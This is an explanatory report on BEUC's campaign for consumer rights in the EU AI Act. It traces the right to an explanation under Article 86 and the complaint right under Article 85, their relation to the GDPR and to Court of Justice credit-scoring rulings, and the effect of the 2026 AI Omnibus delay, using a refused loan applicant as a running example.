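# BEUC's campaign for consumer rights and collective redress in the EU AI Act

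## BEUC and the rights missing from the draft AI Act

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels federation of national consumer groups that represents consumers before the EU institutions. From 2021 it campaigned for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to give people rights they could use themselves. The first draft of the law contained none of the main rights BEUC wanted people to have: to get an explanation when AI plays a part in a decision about them, to complain to a public authority, and to have a consumer organisation go to court on behalf of many people together.

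Consumer groups from six countries founded BEUC in 1962, and the initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. It now has 42 member organisations from 31 countries and more than 50 staff, according to BEUC's *Who we are*. Its income in 2024 was €6.8 million. BEUC's *Financial Information* lists an EU operating grant as the largest part (35.2%), followed by foundation-funded projects (29.9%), membership fees (27.6%) and EU projects BEUC had bid for (4.5%). About two fifths of its income therefore came from the EU, whose laws it tries to change. It takes no corporate funding.

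Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. An AI system scores her creditworthiness, and the bank turns her down.

### A law on the model of product safety

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary published by the European Parliament, describes its purpose as creating a single legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI. The Commission modelled the Act on EU safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, manufacturers check their products against legal requirements before selling them, often using technical standards, and national inspectors monitor the market afterwards. Buyers benefit from these checks but have no part in the procedure.

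Most duties in the draft fell on the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Others fell on the company or body that uses the system in its work, which the draft called the "user" and the final Act calls the "deployer". If a software firm sold the scoring system to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

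Nearly all of these duties concern high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside check under other EU laws. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which has included credit scoring and hiring since the first draft. National market surveillance authorities check whether systems comply and can order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

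In public enforcement, an authority chooses its cases and decides what to order. In private enforcement, the injured person, or an organisation acting for her, asks a court for an order or compensation. The 2021 draft provided only for public enforcement and gave affected people no formal way to prompt an authority to act.

The gap began with the draft's definition of "user", which BEUC's position paper on the proposal, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), pointed out covered only institutions and businesses. It left out people who use AI privately and people on whom somebody else uses AI, such as a loan applicant assessed by a bank. The draft's other provisions followed from this definition. The provider had to make its system understandable to the bank, but nobody had to explain anything to the applicant. If the system failed badly, the provider had to report the incident to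 the authorities but not to the people affected. In a memorandum attached to the proposal, the Commission had promised that redress would be "made possible" where AI infringed fundamental rights, but BEUC found no article that provided for it.

### The position paper of October 2021

BEUC published the paper on 7 October 2021. On rights and redress it asked for the following:

- a right to an explanation of AI decision-making that affects a consumer, whether or not the system processes her personal data;
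- a right to object to an algorithmic decision with a significant impact on her, and to have a human being step in;
- a right to complain to a national authority, or to go to court, when an AI system that affects her infringes the Act, with compensation for both material and non-material damage;
- a duty on companies to run a complaint procedure of their own and to answer within a short time;
- a right for consumer organisations and other civil society groups to represent individuals, and also to file complaints in the general interest without anyone's mandate;
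- the addition of the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive, the EU law under which approved bodies can sue traders on behalf of consumers;
- a reversed burden of proof in disputes with individuals, so that the company using the AI would have to show that it had complied. BEUC tied this one to the practices that the Act bans outright.

BEUC's reason was that the individual, the party most vulnerable to harm from AI, was "also the least protected". It also argued for collective action. Consumers know far less about an AI system than the company that runs it, so BEUC thought they were unlikely to sue alone, and called representative actions the "only realistic possibility" of justice. There were precedents for this. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already let people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and the Commission had just proposed adding another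 new law, the Digital Services Act, to the directive's list.

These demands were one chapter of a much longer paper. BEUC wanted binding principles such as fairness and non-discrimination for every AI system, including low-risk ones, arguing that a consumer harmed by a system does not care which risk category it belonged to. It wanted Annex III to include the setting of insurance premiums. It asked for wider bans, including bans on private companies scoring people's trustworthiness and on most emotion recognition. It also wanted outside bodies, rather than providers, to assess high-risk systems before sale.

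The draft aimed at maximum harmonisation, meaning that member states could not add stricter rules on matters the Act covered. Because the draft defined AI broadly but set requirements for only a narrow group of systems, BEUC feared that it would stop national parliaments from regulating systems the Act left unregulated. Consumers might then be unable to get the rights missing from the Act under national law either.

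BEUC also cited a 2020 survey by its members. In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumers' decisions, and in five other countries 52% did. The survey measured consumers' distrust but didn't establish that they had been harmed. The case for redress rests on the text of the draft and is hard to dispute on that basis.

### Who else asked

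The EU's data protection bodies had made the same criticism before BEUC, in June 2021, less than two months after the proposal. These are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called the absence of the affected individual "a blind spot" and urged the legislators to write rights and remedies into the Act. The criticism carried some weight because it came from public authorities with years of practice handling individuals' complaints. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, also called in September 2021 for a complaint and redress mechanism for people harmed by AI.

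Digital-rights groups also took up the cause. On 30 November 2021, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and 119 other organisations issued a joint statement on the Act, which EDRi published as *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards and had co-written a chapter of BEUC's paper, helped draft the statement.

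In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), EDRi and eight other groups proposed in May 2022 to add to the Act a separate title on the "rights of affected persons", with rights to information, complaint, representation and a remedy. Much of this matches BEUC's list, but the groups also wanted a right not to be subject to a non-compliant AI system and a remedy against the supervisory authority. They pointed out that the draft required some notice to people dealing with limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, but often none to people affected by high-risk systems, such as loan applicants scored by a machine.

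One objection to all of these groups was that other laws already protected her. The draft left the GDPR in place, including its rights to information and complaint. "Least protected" is therefore a fair description of the draft but too strong for EU law as a whole. BEUC answered that the existing rights to learn about automated decisions and to contest them were very limited in scope. EDRi and its partners pointed out that data protection law covers only personal data, and that its rule on automated decisions covers only those that are "solely" automated. They added that discrimination law protects a fixed set of characteristics, and that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is hard to prove. In the loan case, the bank does process personal data. But if an employee looks at the score and signs the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant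 then faces a legal dispute before she gets an explanation.

### From the draft to the law

The AI Act needed the agreement of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments. The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament's lead committees voted in May 2023 and the full Parliament in June 2023. In July 2023, while the two institutions were negotiating, civil society groups were still asking for a framework in which people could challenge AI systems and seek redress, in a statement published by Amnesty International (2023). Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its rules were to apply later.

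BEUC responded on 9 December 2023, as soon as the deal was public, with a statement titled *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). Despite the critical title, BEUC praised two measures it had campaigned for. Consumers would be able to complain to a public authority about an AI system and seek collective redress if a system caused mass harm. Ursula Pachl, then BEUC's deputy director general, singled out the possibility of going to court as a group. BEUC also welcomed the ban on social scoring and the decision to treat AI in insurance as high-risk. It did not mention the right to an explanation, which the final Act also contains.

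Most of the criticism concerned scope. Too many systems, such as virtual assistants and AI-powered toys, remained "basically unregulated" because the Act concentrates on the high-risk category. Emotion recognition would stay legal in many settings, and the large models behind services like ChatGPT would face no compulsory independent audit. BEUC listed these points separately from the new rights, but they affect how useful those rights are, because a consumer can complain that a company has broken the Act only where the Act imposes a duty on that company. The loan applicant is better placed to complain than someone whom a virtual assistant has steered towards a bad purchase, since credit scoring is on the high-risk list and virtual assistants are not.

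### The delay of 2026

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 commonly called the AI Omnibus, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment procedures. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

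The postponement applies to the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set requirements for those systems and impose duties on their providers and deployers. The articles on explanation and complaint are in other parts of the Act.

A transitional rule may matter as much to the loan applicant as the new date. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act will bind its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that day. The bans still apply to these systems, and those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The original Act had a similar exemption with the earlier cut-off, so the delay also gives companies sixteen more months to bring exempt systems into use. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years outside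 the high-risk rules.

BEUC responded on 29 June 2026, the day the Council approved the change. Its *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) called the delay the most consequential part of the deal and named credit scoring, hiring and insurance as areas where companies would not have to prove their systems safe until December 2027. That date is, if anything, optimistic, because older systems are exempt. BEUC also objected that machinery had moved out of the Act's stricter regime and into sector rules not written with AI in mind.

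BEUC welcomed the survival of the stricter rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, though delayed, and the Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the adopted text, the ban starts on 2 December 2026. BEUC was more worried about the next round of simplification, a proposal to amend the GDPR. It expected those changes to make it harder for people to find out how companies use their data and to challenge violations, which would weaken the law consumers have to rely on until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

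## The right to an explanation of a decision made with AI

In 2021, BEUC demanded a right to an explanation that would apply to AI systems in every risk category. Companies would have to tell people that they were using automation, how the system used information and for what purpose, such as ranking offers or tailoring prices. They would also have to explain how the system reached its result to anyone who asked.

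Article 86 of the 2024 Act contains a right to an explanation, but it is much narrower than the one BEUC asked for. The Act does not include a right to object to a decision and have a human intervene, which BEUC also wanted.

### From Article 68c to Article 86

The right came from amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023, which added it as Article 68c (European Parliament, 2024). The negotiators kept the article's structure but cut many of its terms.

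| | Parliament's Article 68c | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All high-risk systems | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| What the person believes the decision harms | Health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being, or other rights arising from the Act | Health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content of the explanation | Role of the system, main parameters of the decision, related input data | Role of the system, main elements of the decision |
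| Exceptions in other laws | Only necessary and proportionate ones that respect the essence of fundamental rights | Any that comply with EU law |
| Relation to the GDPR | Applies alongside it | Applies only where EU law does not already provide the right |

The narrower list of systems doesn't affect the loan applicant, because credit scoring is in Annex III. The removal of "socio-economic well-being" may hurt her a lot, since the most obvious harm from a refused loan is economic. The change to the exceptions is probably smaller than it looks, because EU law has to respect fundamental rights anyway.

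In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a legal report for Austria's consumer ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) examine the change in content. They think "elements" could be broader than "parameters", which suggests technical settings. The deletion of "input data", however, suggests a narrower explanation. They still argue that the bank must disclose the data, because people can hardly exercise their rights without knowing what the decision was based on. That is sensible, but a bank's lawyer will point out that the legislators considered those words and removed them.

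BEUC failed to secure the right to object before the negotiations, because Parliament did not include it in its new chapter on remedies.

### Who can ask

An applicant must meet all the conditions in Article 86. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording, which is available in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online copy of the amended Act.

The right to an explanation requires a decision by a deployer. A bank that runs its own credit-scoring system is both the deployer and the decision-maker. If a credit agency runs the system and sells the score, the agency is the deployer but the bank makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues think the applicant can probably claim an explanation from the agency, because they regard the score as itself a decision that prepares the final one.

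The decision must be based on the system's output, but how heavily is disputed. Recital 171, part of the Act's explanatory and non-binding introduction, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, while the article omits that word. Hospes and colleagues report that one legal commentary excludes decisions that the system only partly prepared. They think the output must have mattered to the result and not merely played a subordinate role. Under either view, a human can make the final decision.

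The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those listed under critical infrastructure. Credit scoring qualifies, apart from systems that detect financial fraud. The Act excludes some listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose little risk, but never those that profile people, which includes scoring a person's creditworthiness.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR uses nearly the same words, and its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the applicant should meet this requirement.

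The last condition is harder. She must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Legal writers disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough, and Hospes and colleagues think it depends on the kind and size of the loss. The phrase "they consider" helps her by making her own view of the harm relevant. If she suspects that her sex or origin worsened her score, she easily meets the condition. But she may need the explanation to find out whether it did, so courts have a reason not to ask for much evidence at this stage.

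### What the bank has to tell her

The bank owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues would expect the bank to explain the system's role by saying at what stage and for what purpose it used the system, how much of the outcome the system determined, and whether an employee could depart from the score and whether one did. The main elements are the factors that led to the refusal.

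Scholars disagree about whether the bank must also disclose how much weight each factor carried. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks it generally need not, unless the weighting is itself a main element. Hospes and colleagues include the weights in the required explanation because they can reveal discrimination. Their argument seems stronger, since an applicant learns almost nothing from a letter that lists her income, address and payment history as factors if she cannot see which of them led to the refusal.

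Article 86 sets no deadline and no rules on form or cost. Hospes and colleagues suggest applying the GDPR's rules, which require an answer within a month, extendable by two months for complex requests, in plain language and free of charge. These are only recommendations until a court rules on the matter. The same Austrian project produced a consumer guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which includes a model letter for requesting an explanation.

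A bank can explain a decision made with AI only if it understands the system's output, so Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret that output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes explanation cards, documents that a provider could supply under Article 13 and a deployer could use to write its explanation. If the provider supplies little information, though, the applicant has no claim against the provider under Article 86. *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, an essay on the legal site MediaLaws, criticises Article 86 for neglecting this split between developer and deployer.

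Under a separate duty in Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when an Annex III system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. They must do this without being asked, but they don't have to give reasons for any particular outcome. Recital 93 adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. The notice matters because deployers have to explain a decision under Article 86 only on request, and people who don't know that AI was involved have no reason to ask.

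### The GDPR and two cases about credit scores

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it. For consumers, the relevant EU law is mostly the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

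Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes both positions. On the generous reading, people could learn why a decision went against them, and on the strict one, only how the system works in general. The EU's Court of Justice has since decided two relevant cases. In each, a woman had been refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

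SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers took the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to do so.

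In February 2025, the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

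The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved.

### The loan refusal, twice

Suppose first that no person looked at the application. The woman applied online, the bank's system scored her, and the software rejected her because her score was too low. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions then apply. She can ask for the kind of explanation the Court described in Dun & Bradstreet, and if the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can also have an employee review her case. This is close to what BEUC wanted in 2021, though it comes from a different law. Article 86 adds little, but it might cover what the GDPR leaves out, such as the influence of non-personal data.

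Now suppose that an employee saw the score, read the file and signed the refusal. If employees sign whatever the system recommends, the decision is still automated in substance. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whose text predates SCHUFA, uses a nearly identical example to explain that Article 22 does not apply when an employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless she is rubber-stamping. SCHUFA has since helped applicants whose score came from an outside agency, but here the bank produced the score itself. The Court relied heavily on the split between agency and lender, and it may not treat an internal score as a decision in itself.

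If it doesn't, Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that entitles her to an explanation. It covers decisions that people and machines made together, and it requires the bank to say how large a part the machine played. It doesn't give her the right to contest the refusal or to have somebody reconsider it.

How often Article 86 will help depends on two disputed thresholds. The more the employee relied on the score, the more likely it is that the GDPR already applies and displaces Article 86. But if she relied on it less, the bank can more easily say that it did not base the decision "mainly" on the output. If courts read both laws in the way least favourable to Article 86, it will cover only a narrow range of cases. Under the reading of Hospes and colleagues, it would cover most refusals in which the score made a real difference. A contribution published by the research programme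 AlgoSoc predicts limits of this kind and describes the right as lingering in the shadow of its GDPR equivalent.

### BEUC's paper of January 2026

BEUC's position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a broader reading of Article 86. It starts from the word "meaningful", which appears in both the AI Act and the GDPR. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court tied the content of the explanation to its purpose, so a person must learn enough to use her other rights under the GDPR. BEUC applies the same logic to the AI Act, under which an explanation would be meaningful only if the applicant could tell from it whether somebody had broken the Act. The bank would have to tell her enough to judge, for example, whether human oversight was effective or whether the system used biased data. She should also be able to spot breaches of other laws, such as those on discrimination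 and unfair commercial practices.

Recital 171 supports this, saying that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the article itself requires the bank to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither covers whether the software firm tested its product properly, which the bank may not know. BEUC goes further still and wants companies to disclose any violation that matters to the consumer's ability to react, which would require a bank to report its own infringements to the customers it turns down. A court would probably want clearer wording before imposing such a duty.

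BEUC accepts in a footnote that, under Article 86(3), Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The applicant whom the software refused without any human involvement would then receive an explanation built around her data protection rights, and BEUC's reading of the AI Act would help her less than applicants whose cases were less automated.

BEUC wants official guidelines to put its reading into practice, and has three procedural proposals for them:

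- Deployers should explain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects proactively, without waiting for a request.
- A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time.
- Consumers should have a two-step route. They would request an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it pointed to a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

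The proposal on proactive explanations has the weakest basis in the text. Article 86 gives a right to "obtain" an explanation, and Hospes and colleagues assume that the person has to ask for it. BEUC refers in one sentence to guidelines that "encourage" proactive explanations and in another to guidelines that "require" them. Guidelines can encourage them, but cannot create duties that the law lacks. They set out how the Commission understands the law, and the Court of Justice is free to disagree. BEUC seems aware of this, because it asks the EU to look at changing the law if guidelines are not enough.

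The reasoned refusal is easier to defend. The GDPR already requires a company that rejects a request to give its reasons within a month. Hospes and colleagues recommend a similar practice under the AI Act, though they acknowledge that the Act does not expressly require it. The two-step route needs no new duty, because both rights already exist. It would produce better complaints, as long as the first step is not a condition for the second. Otherwise, a bank could delay a complaint by not answering.

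BEUC has no proposal on trade secrets, although both credit agencies relied on them. Article 86 doesn't mention them, but its second paragraph allows restrictions that follow from other EU or national law, and companies will try to use it. Hospes and colleagues think that secrecy can protect the source code but cannot justify refusing an explanation altogether. The procedure from Dun & Bradstreet would suit Article 86 well, but it applies under the GDPR, and nobody has yet established that it also applies under Article 86.

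Even a bank that is willing to explain a decision made with AI may struggle to do so. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article on Article 86, notes that scholars doubt how well such rights work in practice when models are complex and hard to explain in terms people understand.

### No guidelines, and a right without effect

The guidelines BEUC wants do not appear to exist yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists what the Commission had issued or drafted by the summer of 2026, including guidelines on banned practices, the definition of an AI system and the classification of high-risk systems, but nothing on Article 86. The Act does instruct the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which contains the duty to notify people. Those guidelines would be a natural place to remind deployers of the right to an explanation.

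It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect today. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, because it is outside the sections that the Omnibus postponed. A consumer lawyer could argue that banks must explain their decisions now, because the article refers to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring.

This argument probably fails. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so until 2 December 2027 there is arguably no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the practical reach of the right follows the high-risk timetable. The transitional rule on older systems, as amended by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, is a bigger obstacle. Read literally, it exempts their operators from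 all of "this Regulation", including Article 86, and not just from the high-risk chapter. A bank that keeps its present scoring system unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act. The notice under Article 26(11) and the provider's information under Article 13 are also postponed.

Two courts have nevertheless asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that its automatic calculation of fees was subject to Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions. Telephone billing does not obviously match any use in Annex III, so the customer may have a problem even apart from the dates. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026), the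 technology writer Adam Leon Smith thought that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

According to EU Law Radar, the referring court in the other case, C-245/25, asks whether a company satisfies the right to an explanation if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional skill and experience. If so, a bank could meet its duty by having an expert review the score, and the loan applicant whose refusal an employee signed would still not know why she was turned down.

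## The right to complain to a public authority

The applicant can complain to a public authority if the bank ignores her request for an explanation, or if its answer suggests that somebody broke the law. BEUC called for an effective complaints procedure in its first reaction to the draft, *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection*.

By October 2021, BEUC had expanded this into linked demands that consumers be able to complain to an authority, that companies handle complaints, and that consumer organisations be able to represent consumers. It modelled the last demand on Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets non-profit bodies complain on people's behalf. BEUC also expected consumers to be confused about where to complain, because the draft Act spread enforcement over many authorities. It wanted the Act to specify which authority should receive a complaint when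 responsibilities overlapped, and which should lead.

Those demands left a gap, because an authority could receive a complaint and do nothing. BEUC took up a remedy for that in 2022.

### The letter of June 2022

On 29 June 2022, BEUC wrote to the two lead committees in Parliament, which were to consider amendments the next day. In the letter, *AI Act consideration of amendments on 30th June* (2022), BEUC welcomed proposals by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the members steering the bill, for a right to complain to a national authority and a right to take that authority to court. BEUC objected that individuals still had no right to be represented by a consumer organisation.

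BEUC then backed three amendments on the right to complain (2771 to 2773), four on representation by an independent non-profit organisation (2774, 2778, 2781 and 2784), three on court action against an authority (2779, 2780 and 2782), and one on collective redress. The letter did not mention the duty on companies to handle complaints.

### The Council's wording prevails

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sent to ministers for approval that December, dealt with complaints in Article 63(11), the last paragraph of a long article on market surveillance. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a separate chapter on remedies, with a right to complain to a public authority in Article 68a and a right to sue that authority in Article 68b.

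| | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Article 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Any person or organisation | Individuals and groups of individuals | Any person or organisation |
| Subject of the complaint | Any suspected infringement of the Act | A suspected infringement by an AI system "relating to" the person | Any suspected infringement of the Act |
| Duty of the authority | Take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures | Inform the complainant of progress and outcome | Take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures |
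| If the authority does nothing | No provision | Court action, including after three months without news | No provision |

Parliament took its version from the GDPR without adapting it carefully. Article 68b calls the complainant "the data subject", a term from data protection law, and Article 68a refers to a court remedy under "Article 78", the GDPR article that provides it.

The final wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), is nearly identical to the Council's. The negotiators kept Parliament's heading, more or less, and an opening clause that preserves other remedies. They cut the duty to inform the complainant, the three-month limit and all of Article 68b.

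Recital 170 offers some explanation, stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems affect. BEUC's campaign started from the view that existing law did not. The recital is partly right about the loan applicant, who has remedies under the GDPR, but these don't help her if the authority enforcing the AI Act ignores her complaint.

BEUC had wanted a different result, and in July 2023 it asked the negotiators to keep Parliament's approach to users' rights and redress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. But the Council's wording suits BEUC better on one point. Parliament would have let only individuals complain, and only about systems relating to them. Under Article 85, BEUC or one of its members can complain in its own name about any system, without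 a mandate. BEUC had asked for this right in 2021. The GDPR, by contrast, lets each member state decide whether organisations may complain without a mandate.

Two other demands, a duty on companies to handle complaints and an equivalent of Article 80, were in neither institution's text when the negotiations began. A consumer organisation can file its own complaint about the bank's scoring system, but the AI Act gives it no right to act in the applicant's name. For that, she would have to rely on national rules about representation.

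### How an authority uses a complaint

Under Article 85, a complainant needs only "grounds to consider" that somebody has infringed the Act. They do not have to prove the infringement or show that it harmed them.

How authorities handle a complaint depends on Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. The Council's draft cited two of its provisions. One lists complaints among the factors authorities weigh when they decide what to inspect, along with a product's hazards and the company's past record. The other requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints. The final article refers to the regulation as a whole.

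A complaint is therefore closer to a tip-off than to a legal claim. Article 85 does not provide for a reply, a deadline or compensation. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, describe the right to complain as a right to flag infringements and point out that the authority does not have to issue a decision. They recommend pressing authorities to tell complainants whether and how they used a complaint. Authorities could do this under their own procedures, without any change to the Act.

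The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. Under Article 77, the data protection authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their complaint. Under Article 78, they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months or disagree with a binding decision. In two cases involving SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a GDPR complaint is not like a petition and that national courts must fully review the authority's decisions.

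Both credit-score rulings that now define the right to an explanation began with complaints to data protection authorities. In the German case, the authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and the complainant sued the authority. If she had only had a right like the one in Article 85, the case might well have ended with that refusal.

### Freedom to set priorities

There is a reasonable argument for the weaker right. Market surveillance authorities have limited staff and are supposed to look for the most dangerous systems. People complain about the harm they notice, but much of the harm AI can do is hard to notice. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that an AI system scored her. An authority that had to investigate and decide every complaint could spend its time on visible annoyances while a biased hiring tool went unexamined. Article 85 also lets anyone complain, including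 a competitor of the company concerned.

The need to prioritise is an argument against making authorities investigate every complaint, but it does not explain why complainants should get no answer. Parliament's text required the authority to handle the complaint and keep the complainant informed, not to investigate everything. EU competition law shows that such duties can coexist with priorities. Since the *Automec* judgment of 1992, the Commission has been free to reject a competition complaint that isn't important enough to pursue, but it must examine the complaint carefully and give reasons, which a court can review. Even under the GDPR, the Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority need not impose a corrective measure for every breach it finds.

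National administrative law may fill some of the gap. Many countries require authorities to answer letters from the public or allow lawsuits over inaction. But some, such as Germany, generally let a person sue only if the law gives her a personal entitlement to what she is asking for. Article 85 lets anyone complain, affected or not, and this may count against the applicant because the right looks less like one meant to protect her in particular.

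She could also invoke Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees a remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. This is a serious argument, because the heading of Article 85 uses the word "right" and recital 170 uses the word "entitled". But the right contains so little that even if a court ordered the authority to take her complaint into account, the authority could do so and still take no action. The general EU principle of good administration, which also binds national authorities when they apply EU law, could get her an answer within a reasonable time, but neither it nor Article 47 would get her an investigation.

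### The loan applicant complains

The applicant first has to find the right authority. For AI systems that banks use in providing financial services, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The Council of the EU included this rule in its 2022 text, and it is now in Article 74(6) of the Act. Member states may choose another authority if they can justify it.

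Suppose she writes to the supervisor that the bank refused to explain its decision and that she suspects the score put women at a disadvantage. Unlike her, the supervisor can obtain the system's technical documentation, the data used to train and test it and, if other checks prove insufficient, its source code. The main strength of complaining is that one well-founded letter could lead the supervisor to order changes that help every later applicant. But the complaint won't get her the loan, and the Act gives the supervisor no power to award her compensation. Confidentiality rules also limit what the supervisor may tell her.

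A consumer who suspects discrimination can also approach a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Article 77 of the AI Act gives these bodies access to documentation about high-risk systems, but the AI Omnibus now routes their requests through the market surveillance authority. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a response to the Commission's proposal, warned that this could turn market surveillance authorities into gatekeepers. The European Parliament and Council of the EU partly addressed this concern by requiring the authority to respond without undue delay and letting equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

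What she can complain about depends mostly on when she complains. Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the bank's duties as a deployer of a high-risk system start only on 2 December 2027. Until then she can complain about rules already in force, such as the ban on social scoring, which might be relevant if the bank had scored her on her behaviour in an unrelated part of her life. She would have little to allege over an ordinary credit score. BEUC warned in its response that delaying the transparency duties would also make it harder to complain.

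Even after 2027, the exemption for older systems could defeat her complaint. According to a recital of the Omnibus, if a single unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays unchanged. A bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 and still benefit from the exemption because another bank had bought the same model in 2027, and the applicant would have no obvious way to find this out.

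For now, a GDPR complaint to the data protection authority is her better option. The bank's duties under that law already apply, and she can sue the authority if it doesn't update her within three months. She can also complain under the AI Act, since Article 85 of that act leaves other remedies intact.

### Late authorities, and how independent they are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Some missed the deadline, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU did not say how many when they postponed the high-risk rules. People in a country with no designated authority can make little use of a right to complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority".

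BEUC has also been concerned about who these authorities answer to. It led a joint letter to the European Commission, which co-signatory CAIDP Europe describes in *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. The signatories considered impartial oversight necessary for protecting consumers and limiting bias. The Commission can press governments on this but does not choose the authorities.

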